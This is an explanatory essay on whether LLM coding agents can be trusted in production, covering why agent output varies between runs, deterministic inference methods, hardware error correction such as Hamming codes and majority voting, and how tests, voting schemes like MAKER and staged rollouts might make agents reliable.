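# Can LLM coding agents be trusted in production? Non-determinism and the comparison with hardware error correction

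## What a coding agent does and why its output varies

A coding agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read, write, run and test code towards a goal. The model on its own only produces text. Given some text, it computes which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, supplies the request and the relevant files, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results as text, and controls when the model is called again.

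Suppose an online shop charges some customers tax twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The model writes a command to search the project for "tax". The harness runs the search and appends the results to the text. The model then writes a command to open one of the files, followed by an edit. Next it writes a command to run the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. If a test fails, the harness appends the error message too, and the model tries another edit. When the tests pass, the agent usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project's main code. Someone reviews it, merges it and deploys it. The change is then in production, the live system that real users or other systems depend on.

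Vendors' manuals describe much the same routine. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra tends to test thoroughly before it treats a coding task as complete, sometimes more broadly than a small task requires, and it can hand parts of a job to subagents that work in parallel. Under the guide's sample instructions, the agent does as much of the work as it can and leaves the merge or deployment for the user to approve. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Fable 5.2, at its higher effort settings, also started subagents to review its own work, which the previous version did not do on the same tasks.

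An agent given the tax request twice will probably produce two different pull requests. Non-determinism means that the same request can give different output on different runs. It has several causes, only one of which is deliberate.

### Why two runs differ

The deliberate cause is sampling. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. If token i has the score z(i), its probability is

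p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. A lower T shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token, and "temperature zero" means that the software always takes that token and draws nothing at all.

Output still varies at temperature zero, even though that setting should make every run the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He with Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, is the best-known demonstration. The lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were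 identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight runs can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct answers, so the other 992 must have diverged many more times later.

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store these numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. The lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals.

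The order of addition can change between two identical requests because the load on the server changes. The lab rejects the common guess that, for language models, the order depends on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first, since multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives results identical to the last bit. To save time, a server runs many users' requests through the model together, in a batch. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide it differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, each core can work out a whole sum by itself, but with a small one some cores would stand idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which makes the logits very slightly different. Usually the difference has no effect, but it can swap two tokens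 that are almost tied.

Given exactly the same set of requests, then, the server would repeat itself. But no user controls what everybody else is sending.

A single swapped token can redirect everything after it, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this on a small Llama model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran them again while the server took in six requests a second, and compared the outputs over 512 tokens. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After it, for most requests, almost none matched before the next difference. (They counted tokens, so the result doesn't show how far the answers differed in meaning.)

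The effect should be larger in an agent's run than in a chat answer, because the swapped token may be part of a file name or a command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads at every later step. Two runs that open different files first can end in different designs. Tools also add variation, because test logs contain times, web pages change and network calls fail. Even a deterministic model would then be continuing from different text.

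The model also changes often. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list the launches of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between 22 September and 9 November 2026. At the end of September, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 users two months to move to another model. Switching models can change results without causing an error. Opus 5.5 reasons at medium effort by default and Fable 5.2 at high effort, so Anthropic warns that changing only the model's name will change cost, speed and results.

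### Deterministic inference in 2026

Engineers can remove the variation that comes from server load. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the kernels to be "batch-invariant", meaning that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For the attention step, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, the lab fixed the size of each chunk of a sum instead of the number of chunks. A sum over 1,000 entries becomes three chunks of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel might split it into four chunks of 250, or into a different number if the server were busier. With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

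The batch-invariant kernels were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones. The lab then cut this to 42 seconds by improving the attention kernel. These were early figures for code that nobody had seriously optimised.

Both widely used open-source programs for serving models soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for one of them, SGLang, in the same month. The other, vLLM, has a mode that its *Batch Invariance* page still labels as beta, with a list of tested open-weight models and a warning about performance. The page's example uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator. According to the page, the output is still identical.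 Random sampling therefore doesn't prevent identical output, provided the software can replay the draws and the logits stay the same.

Running these modes slows a busy server considerably. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests at once at a total of 931 tokens a second. When just one request needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total dropped to about 415. They suggest this may be why engineers have largely confined deterministic inference to debugging and verification. Their scheme generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in fixed-size windows, and rolls back wherever the two results disagree, so that only the requests that need determinism require the extra computation. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batches so that the kernels always receive work of a repeatable shape and can keep their usual optimisations.

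The production modes do not always give identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. Three of the four deterministic configurations matched every time on one Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test on a Gemma model. A mismatch in the last bits may not change any token, and the team avoids calling these results bugs. Their own engine, verified with machine-checked proofs, matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It ran faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than the ordinary mode of either program.

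All of this helps people who run open-weight models on their own machines. But most users of the strongest coding models rent them from the companies that made them, and those companies now offer fewer controls than they used to. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any GPT-6 request that uses reasoning, and developers cannot turn off reasoning on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic tells developers to omit the setting for Fable 5.2. Gemini 3.6 Flash still accepts a temperature but ignores it, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. Nobody outside these companies can set up the Feynman experiment on these models the way the lab ran it.

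Setting a seed gives a little more assurance of repeatable output, with conditions. Google's *Content generation parameters* promises a "best effort" but no guarantee, and OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the output as "(mostly)" deterministic. Microsoft's instructions for the setting add that requests allowing longer outputs generally repeat less well, which affects agents because their outputs are long. Cohere makes the strongest promise, the same tokens for the same seed, though a model update may void it. Agents that use tools may not have a seed setting at all. OpenAI requires its newer Responses interface for any use of tools with GPT-6 Astra, and a user on the company's forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports finding no seed setting in that interface.

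For a hosted coding agent in late 2026, then, the sensible assumption is that a run will not repeat.

### Unrepeatable, unpredictable and wrong

People who object to non-determinism in coding agents often have one of three complaints, and fixing one may not help with the others.

Unrepeatable output is mainly a problem for debugging. *The Bug You Can't Reproduce Because the Model Picked a Different Token*, an essay on an engineering blog, describes a common case. A user reports a failure, an engineer replays the request, it works, and the engineer closes the ticket. But the model generated a new output for the replay, and one success says very little about how often the request fails. The essay recommends recording everything that went into the request, including the full prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings and the exact model version, and then running it many times. The engineer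 may never see the original failure again, but can learn that the request fails, say, 4% of the time, and can check whether a change lowers that rate.

Whether an output can be predicted is a separate question from whether it repeats. A hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length code, always gives the same output for the same input, yet nobody can guess that output without running it. Similarly, a coding agent on perfectly deterministic servers would always write the same program for the same request, but the developer would not know in advance which program, and a slightly reworded request might produce a different one. Conversely, a process that never repeats can be quite predictable over many runs. At a steady failure rate of 4%, ten thousand requests will produce roughly 400 failures.

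Wrong output is a separate problem from varying output. Two runs may sort a list by different methods and both be right. The first split in the Feynman experiment was similarly harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. A fully deterministic agent, meanwhile, can write the same bug every time. Similarly, Qin and colleagues note that an engine could satisfy their definition of determinism and still compute something other than what the model specifies. Batch-invariant kernels make mistakes easier to study but no less frequent.

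How much each complaint matters depends on what the agent is for. When an agent writes code that people or programs check before release, the variation stops once the code is saved. The shop's tax fix then runs as any human-written fix would. Chance affected which fix the agent wrote, but there is time before release to find out whether it is any good, so some practitioners think repeatability hardly matters here.

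An agent that acts directly on a live system leaves no such gap by default. It may restart servers, alter database records or respond to an alarm, and each command is newly sampled from the model and takes effect as soon as the harness runs it. Each command therefore has to be either checked before it runs or reversible, because running the agent again won't bring back a deleted table. OpenAI's sample instructions make roughly this distinction. They encourage the agent to take reversible steps by itself, but make an exception for actions that are "clearly destructive or irreversible".

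In both uses, the central component will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can predict on which run. Computer engineers have faced a problem that at least looks similar. Memory chips occasionally flip a stored bit at random, but engineers built dependable machines from them by adding checks and redundancy, which means extra bits or copies that let a machine detect an error or correct it by majority vote. Can the same methods make a coding agent fit for production, and how reliable would it have to be?

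## How hardware engineers made unreliable bits dependable

A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays in the atmosphere, and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging, can knock charge loose as they pass through the silicon. If enough of that charge collects in the wrong place, a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. The fault is transient because the chip is unharmed and the bit works again once the computer writes the right value back. Electrical noise on a cable can also change a bit by making the receiver misread the voltage.

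Other bit errors recur because they come from parts that have worn out or were barely good enough to begin with, such as a capacitor that leaks or a transistor that is too slow when hot.

Memory errors are frequent on average but concentrated in a small share of memory modules. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder and Pinheiro, 2009) analyzed two and a half years of records from Google's servers and found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours of operation per megabit. At the lower rate, eight gigabytes of memory would average more than one error an hour. Yet only a little over 8% of modules had any error in a given year. Most of the errors came from damaged hardware, and one damaged cell can produce the same error thousands of times.

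*Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2015) counted faults (the causes) instead of errors (the wrong values). On Hopper, a supercomputer in California with about 6,000 nodes, 79% of the faults in main memory affected a single bit, and slightly more than half of those were transient.

Bit errors are common on ordinary computers and phones too. Gabriele Svelto, who analyses crash reports for the Firefox browser, found signs of a possible bit flip in about 25,000 of the 470,000 reports from one week. He thinks the true share is at least twice that, and that hardware may cause up to a tenth of the crashes.

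### Parity and Hamming's code

The simplest protection is a parity bit, one extra bit chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. The data 1011 has three 1s, so its parity bit is 1 and the computer stores 10111. If one bit flips, the number of 1s becomes odd, and the computer detects an error. It can't identify which bit flipped, and if two bits flip, it misses the error because the count is even again.

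In 1950, Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a way to find the flipped bit. It uses several parity bits, each covering a different group of positions. A block with four data bits has seven positions, numbered 1 to 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the parity bits, and positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data.

| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
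| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The data 1011 from the earlier example fills positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, in that order. The first group has two 1s among its data bits, so check bit 1 is 0. The second has three, so check bit 2 is 1. The third has two, so check bit 4 is 0. The computer stores 0110011.

If a particle then flips position 6, the computer reads 0110001. Check bit 1's group still has an even number of 1s, but the groups of check bits 2 and 4 have odd numbers, so those two checks fail. Adding their numbers gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error. The computer flips position 6 back and recovers 1011. This works because every position belongs to a different combination of groups, and Hamming numbered the groups so that each combination adds up to its position. The same method finds errors in the check bits. If only check 4 fails, the flipped bit is check bit 4 itself.

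This scheme fails when two bits flip. If positions 6 and 7 both change, the computer reads 0110000, only check 1 fails, and the computer flips position 1, which was correct. The data comes out as 1000, with no warning. Adding a parity bit that covers the whole word lets the computer detect double flips. A single flip makes the total number of 1s odd, while a double flip leaves it even but still makes some of the group checks fail. When the computer sees an even total and failed group checks, it can report an error that it cannot repair.

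The scheme needs proportionally fewer check bits as words get longer. With r check bits there are 2^r possible patterns of passed and failed checks, and the code needs one pattern for "no error" and one for each bit position. Seven check bits are enough for 64 data bits, since 2^7 = 128 is more than the 72 patterns needed. The overall parity bit brings the total to eight, so 12.5% more memory lets a computer correct any single flip in a 64-bit word and detect any double flip.

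Server memory modules carry extra chips for this purpose. Each module in Hopper had two sets of 18 chips, with 16 chips in each set holding data and two holding check bits. Every chip supplied four bits at a time, so each set supplied 64 data bits and 8 check bits. Servers may also "scrub" their memory, reading through it at intervals and repairing single flips before a second one occurs in the same word. Cielo, another supercomputer that Sridharan and colleagues studied, scrubbed its memory every 24 hours.

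### Checksums and majority votes

Error detection is enough for a message sent over a network, because the sender still has the original and can resend it. The sender computes a checksum, a short number derived from all the bits of the message, and sends it with the message. The receiver repeats the computation and asks for the message again if the two numbers differ. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly scrambled message has about one chance in four billion of passing the check.

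Storage systems also use checksums, but they recover from a mismatch by reading another copy of the data instead of asking for it to be sent again. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a 2008 study of 1.53 million disk drives at the storage company NetApp recorded more than 400,000 checksum mismatches over 41 months. The disk controllers had missed 30,000 of them, and the system found these only when it scrubbed its disks.

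Calculations are harder to protect, because nobody has the right answer to compare with. An expensive but general remedy is to build three copies of a circuit, give all three the same input, and take the majority answer. Let each copy be wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. Together that makes

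3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01, the majority vote is wrong with probability of about 0.0003, so tripling the hardware makes failures more than 30 times rarer. The benefit shrinks as p grows and disappears at p = 0.5. At p = 0.6, the vote is wrong 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single copy.

The formula assumes that the voter never fails, but a voter consists of the same sort of parts as everything else. John von Neumann dealt with this in lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Suppose a voter gives the opposite of the right output with probability e, and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability p. Its output is then wrong with probability

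e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³).

If each voter errs with probability e = 0.01 and the initial inputs are wrong 10% of the time, one layer of voters cuts the signal error rate to 3.7% and a second cuts it to 1.4%. Further layers keep it just above 1%. With e = 0.2, the error rate instead rises to 22%, then 27%, and eventually 50%, which is no better than chance. The threshold for this kind of voter is e = 1/6. Gates that also compute between votes need a lower error rate, and von Neumann's construction needed one below about 0.7%.

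A single wire can't be more reliable than the last gate that drives it, so von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of wires and read the signal as a 1 if nearly all the wires carried a 1. If the gates' error rate is below the threshold, adding wires to the bundle can make the chance of misreading a signal arbitrarily small. Reliable computation is therefore possible with unreliable gates, although his examples needed thousands of wires per signal.

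### What error correction depends on

These methods work well under certain conditions, and memory and wires meet most of them:

- Errors are rare. Hamming's code can repair one flip per word, and von Neumann's result holds only below the threshold.
- Errors are mostly independent. Suppose that p is still 0.01 but one failure in ten hits all three copies at once. The vote then fails about 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%, and extra copies cannot bring that below 0.1%. (Separately written programs can fail together as well, for reasons of their own.)
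- Errors are transient. Sending a message again helps only if the disturbance has passed, and a permanently stuck bit uses up the one repair that its word is allowed. Memory meets this condition only in part: damaged hardware caused most of the errors on Google's servers, and nearly half of the single-bit faults on Hopper were permanent.
- Every bit has a defined correct value, namely whatever the computer wrote or sent. The circuit that checks a word of memory doesn't need any information about what the word is for.
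- The checker is far simpler than what it checks. Four gates can take a majority vote on one bit, whether the three circuits that produced it have a hundred gates each or a billion. Engineers can test such a small part thoroughly, and it seldom fails.

Engineers design chips to create some of these conditions. For example, a single particle can flip several neighbouring cells, and a code that repairs one bit per word cannot correct them if they belong to the same word. Chip designers therefore often assign neighbouring cells to different words, so that one strike causes single-bit errors in several words, which the code can repair.

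That doesn't help when a whole memory chip fails, since one chip may supply four bits of the same word. Codes known as chipkill can correct any error confined to a single chip. Sridharan and colleagues considered the ordinary code, which corrects one flip and detects two, "poorly suited" to modern memory. They estimated that it could miss up to 20 errors per billion hours for each chip. Hopper had about 1.7 million chips, so at that rate a machine of its size would suffer an undetected error roughly every 29 hours. (Hopper itself used a form of chipkill.)

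### Processors that compute the wrong answer

In 2021, engineers at Facebook (now Meta) and Google described processors that occasionally computed wrong results without signaling an error. They call this problem silent data corruption, and it meets the conditions much less well.

The main example in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a Facebook paper, is a program that calculated the sizes of files before decompressing them. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), on DSHR's Blog, quotes the example at length. Core 59 of one processor computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, although it correctly computed 142 for 1.1^52. Because the size was zero, the program skipped the file, and files went missing from a database. The machine's logs showed no fault. Error-correcting memory couldn't help, because the number was already wrong when the core sent it to memory, and the memory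 stored it correctly.

*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021), a paper from Google, calls such processor cores "mercurial". DSHR's Blog quotes the paper's figure of a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines, along with the case of a core that made matching mistakes in encryption and decryption. Encrypting and then decrypting a file on that core returned the original, so the obvious check passed, but decrypting the encrypted file on any other core produced gibberish.

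Later measurements are more exact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at Alibaba over 32 months and found that 3.61 in 10,000 silently corrupted data, and that newer chips were no better (*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, 2023). Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation.

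These numbers are still small, so errors remain rare. But the faults are not transient, and checking a calculation is much harder than checking stored data. Wang and colleagues ask how anyone would know that an instruction has given a wrong result. In one of their cases, the faulty instruction was part of the checksum calculation, so the system kept reporting mismatches that the fault had caused.

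Running an instruction twice on the same processor can expose even a permanent defect, because the defect can give different results depending on what else the processor has been doing. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) rewrote test programs so that the processor repeats many of its instructions and compares the results. They ran these programs on more than 3,000 suspect servers at Google and identified 100 as defective. In the main set of tests, the new checks caught 39% more defective servers than the programs' original checks. On a smaller group of servers, in 24% of the cases that the checks caught, both results were wrong but differed from each other. The comparison misses a defect that gives the same wrong result twice, and none of the team's tests found any error on six of 20 servers that earlier tests had confirmed as defective.

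The problem also affects the graphics processors that train language models. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tried a checksum designed for matrix multiplication on 15 faulty machines, and it flagged errors frequently on only one. Three of the machines had shown no errors in a related test. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective processors at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices, and 40% of the faults appeared only about a year after installation. ByteDance now reruns suspect training steps on separate groups of processors and compares the results bit by bit. This works only if healthy processors produce identical results, so the engineers first had to make them add numbers in the same order every time, much as Thinking Machines Lab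 did for language models.

So companies guard against bad processors largely by testing them. Alibaba caught about 90% of its faulty processors before putting them into service. Meta retests every machine every 45 to 60 days and runs shorter tests alongside normal work. Some wrong results still get through between tests.

### Two failures in aircraft

Aircraft rely on redundancy more than most machines do, and fly where cosmic rays are stronger. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 reportedly pitched downwards without a command from the pilots. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls of A320-family aircraft. Reuters put the number affected at about 6,000, more than half the global fleet (*Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*, 2025). The European regulator ordered airlines to replace certain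 flight-control computers before the next flight, according to AirlineGeeks (*A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive*, 2025). Kammel and Philip (2025) reported for Bloomberg that most of the jets needed only a quick software update in the cockpit. The Nation Thailand reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix by the following Monday.

Avionics engineers expect bit flips at altitude. Tom's Hardware's *Airbus orders immediate software fix for 6000 A320 jets* lists error-correcting memory among the usual protections and describes the October incident as a rare interaction between hardware and software. The exact failure path was still under investigation when the article was published. Radiation strikes each aircraft independently, but thousands of aircraft shared the weakness that made a strike dangerous.

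An earlier accident shows in more detail how redundancy can fail. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down abruptly over the Indian Ocean. James Albright, a pilot, quotes the Australian accident report on the cause. Three units supplied the flight computers with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. For most measurements the computers took the middle of three values, which works like a vote. For the angle of attack they averaged two values and used all three to filter out bad readings. When they detected a bad reading, they kept the previous value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted whatever reading came next.

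One unit began sending brief false spikes. The filter stopped almost all of them, but when a second spike arrived exactly 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers took it as real. Some people have since blamed a bit flip for the spikes, but Albright doubts this explanation. Whatever caused them, the filter had a design fault that would have let two spikes 1.2 seconds apart through every time.

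## The case that checking and redundancy can do the same for coding agents

Many people who build software with coding agents say that relying on an unreliable part is nothing new. In their view, a coding agent is a noisy component, like a memory chip that flips bits, and a system can be reliable even if none of its parts are. They think developers should work on the system around the model instead of waiting for a model that never makes mistakes.

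Vivek Haldar makes this argument in his essay *But LLMs are not deterministic!* He had earlier claimed that language models are the next step after compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Critics objected that a compiler, unlike a model, gives the same output every time. Haldar replies that all of engineering consists of "combining unreliable, unpredictable components into reliable, predictable systems". With language models, he would do this through clear specifications, tests and feedback loops, some of which include a person. He thinks programming is an especially easy case because a developer can run the generated code and check whether it works as intended.

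Haldar also lists parts of ordinary software that vary from run to run, such as caches and the order in which parallel threads execute. These examples are weaker than the hardware ones because, in a correctly written program, they affect the timing but not the answer, whereas an agent's variation can determine whether the answer is right. His other example, the classic paper "End-to-end Arguments in System Design", is more useful. Its main illustration is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. However reliable the disks and the network are, the program still has to compare the finished copy with the original. For a coding agent, the most important check is therefore a final one of what the software does.

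*Odds Law* (2026) offers a counterpart for problem-solving to von Neumann's proof about unreliable gates, with the quality of the checker replacing the quality of the gates. It measures that quality with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the checker is to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Suppose a test suite passes 95% of right patches and 5% of wrong ones. The ratio is 19, so a patch with an even chance of being right has odds of 19 to 1 after passing. Passing a second check of the same quality raises the odds to 361 to 1, provided the two checks make mistakes independently. *Odds Law* emphasizes that the gain is limited if they don't.

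Some industries have used redundancy for programs as well as chips. In *Vision*, a talk on whether software could have zero bugs, Schleier-Smith (2025) cites the Airbus A320, whose control software was written in several versions by separate teams for different processors and operating systems. Engineers call this N-version programming, in which several programs are written separately from one specification and their outputs are compared or put to a vote. Schleier-Smith also cites three successive versions of the Space Shuttle's software, each 420,000 lines long, which had one reported error each.

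Schleier-Smith estimates that this kind of care cost about $1,000 a line for the Shuttle software in 1990, or $2,500 in 2025 money, compared with $10 to $100 for typical production software. But he also estimates that agents write code at least 1,000 times more cheaply than people do, and probably 10,000 times. If the most careful methods multiply the cost by 100, high-assurance software could still end up 100 times cheaper than ordinary software is today, or 10 times cheaper at the lower estimate. This forecast uses very round numbers, leaves out the cost of people's time, and assumes that agents can do the checking well.

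### Software counterparts of the hardware methods

Most of the methods that hardware engineers use have a rough equivalent for coding agents.

| In hardware | With coding agents |
|---|---|
| Parity bits and checksums | Tests, type checkers and proofs that flag wrong code |
| Resending a damaged message | Running the agent again, usually with the error message |
| Three circuits and a majority vote | Several runs or several models, and a rule for choosing among the results |
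| Reading another copy of damaged data | Rolling back to the last version that worked |
| Scrubbing memory, retesting processors in service | Monitoring the software after release |

Retrying is in one respect more powerful with an agent than on a network, which can only resend the same bits. An agent can read why the last attempt failed and try something else, so a retry may fix a mistake that repetition would reproduce. GitHub Next's *Agency is the New Resilience* recommends designing systems to support this by explaining in detail why a request was invalid, giving resources clear identifiers, and reporting which parts of a failed operation succeeded.

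Rollback and monitoring are for errors that get past every earlier check. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) suggest treating agent-written code as possibly compromised until independent evidence clears it. They would run it first on recorded or simulated traffic, then on a copy of live traffic whose results no user sees, then for a small group of users, and finally for everyone, with automated health checks and a rollback the team has already tested. A mistake can still get through, but it reaches fewer people. Krentsel and colleagues expect less from adding AI reviewers, because reviewers who work from the same incomplete requirements can all overlook the same omission.

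These methods work better for an agent whose code waits for release than for one that acts directly on a live system, where some commands can't be undone. Schleier-Smith makes a similar exception to his own claim for systems whose product is the model's responses themselves. He thinks non-determinism and the enormous number of possible states keep established verification methods from being applied directly to those systems.

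### A million steps without an error

The most developed demonstration of voting is MAKER. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which for 20 disks is 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading reasoning models solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more. This is unsurprising, since a model that gets 99% of moves right will on average make a mistake within about 100 moves.

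MAKER uses a separate model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which the harness puts into the next prompt. No call has to process a long history, which tends to make models less accurate.

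For each move, the harness collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, the harness accepts an answer at 3–0 but asks for at least one more reply at 3–1.

The harness also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, because preliminary tests had linked both to wrong answers. In one long reply, the model misread which disks were free to move, found three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the token limit. Discarding such a reply loses little, since the harness can query the model again.

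The team's formula for the chance of success covers the splitting and the voting. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case for the vote. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It contains k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones, so its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. That factor is the same for every such pair of sequences, so the right answer wins a step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For s steps in a row, assuming that errors are independent, the probability becomes

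(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these chances of finishing without an error. A lead of k = 1 means no voting.

| Accuracy of one reply | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 99% |

In theory, even 90% accuracy would be enough, since k = 8 would give a 98% chance of success. If accuracy is below 50%, voting makes errors more likely in this worst case, as it does with three circuits.

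The required lead, k, grows slowly, with the logarithm of s. At 99% accuracy, raising k by one makes a wrong decision 99 times less likely, so a puzzle 99 times as long needs a lead of only one more vote. A million steps needed k = 4, so about a hundred million would need k = 5.

The rule is also much more reliable than a majority vote among three replies. If each reply is right 99.9% of the time, a majority vote would choose the wrong move about three times in a million, and the whole puzzle would be solved only about 4% of the time. Requiring a lead of three takes barely more replies, an average of 3.006 per move, and solves the puzzle 99.9% of the time. It does better because it adds replies on the moves where the first three disagree, and only on those.

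This approach depends on splitting the task into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each reply, because long replies rarely match exactly.

### What happened in the run

Before the full run, the team measured several models' error rates on a sample of moves. The rates barely changed as the number of disks increased, and small models did about as well as more advanced reasoning models. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models and needed k = 3 for a 95% chance of success. In two separate runs over 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times.

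MAKER then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Three rounds of voting settled the great majority, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

One move took 18 rounds of voting. The correct move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13, but some replies moved disk 13 onto the peg where disk 2 was on top. The model had read that peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. Some of these replies then wrote disk 13 at the beginning of the list and others at the end. MAKER compares the resulting positions as well as the moves, so it counted the same illegal move as two different answers, which split the wrong votes. The vote would have been closer if those replies had agreed on the position.

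There were other signs that the errors were not fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such moves at most, and with long replies allowed there were many more, especially when the harness tried to repair badly formatted answers. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average accuracy. Its main benefit was to remove some of the double errors. (How often coding agents repeat each other's mistakes is a larger subject, with its own evidence.)

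MAKER met most of the conditions that make hardware error correction work. Errors were rare, every step had one right answer, and the voter was a few lines of ordinary code that checked whether replies matched exactly. But the researchers arranged much of this by choosing the puzzle and supplying the strategy. They tested only what they call execution (carrying out a known plan), not insight (finding the plan). An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle in a few lines, though the team replies that it wanted to test long execution, not to find a solution.

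Fixing the shop's double tax charge mostly requires insight, since nobody gives the agent a list of steps. Two correct fixes may share almost no code, so an exact comparison would count them as different answers.

A preliminary experiment went a little further by not giving the agents a plan in advance. Agents broke multiplication problems into smaller ones themselves, and other agents voted on how to split each problem and how to combine the results. This version solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. Each problem still had a single correct answer.

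### Calculated and measured reliability

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader claim for the same idea. It is named after a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system splits office work, such as checking invoices or routing customer complaints, into small tasks and gives each task to five agents built on different companies' models. A program groups answers with similar meanings, and if no group is large enough, the system adds more agents, up to 13. A language model then picks the best answer from the largest group. The paper reports that agents with a 5% error rate together reach the 3.4 standard, a 14,700-fold improvement.

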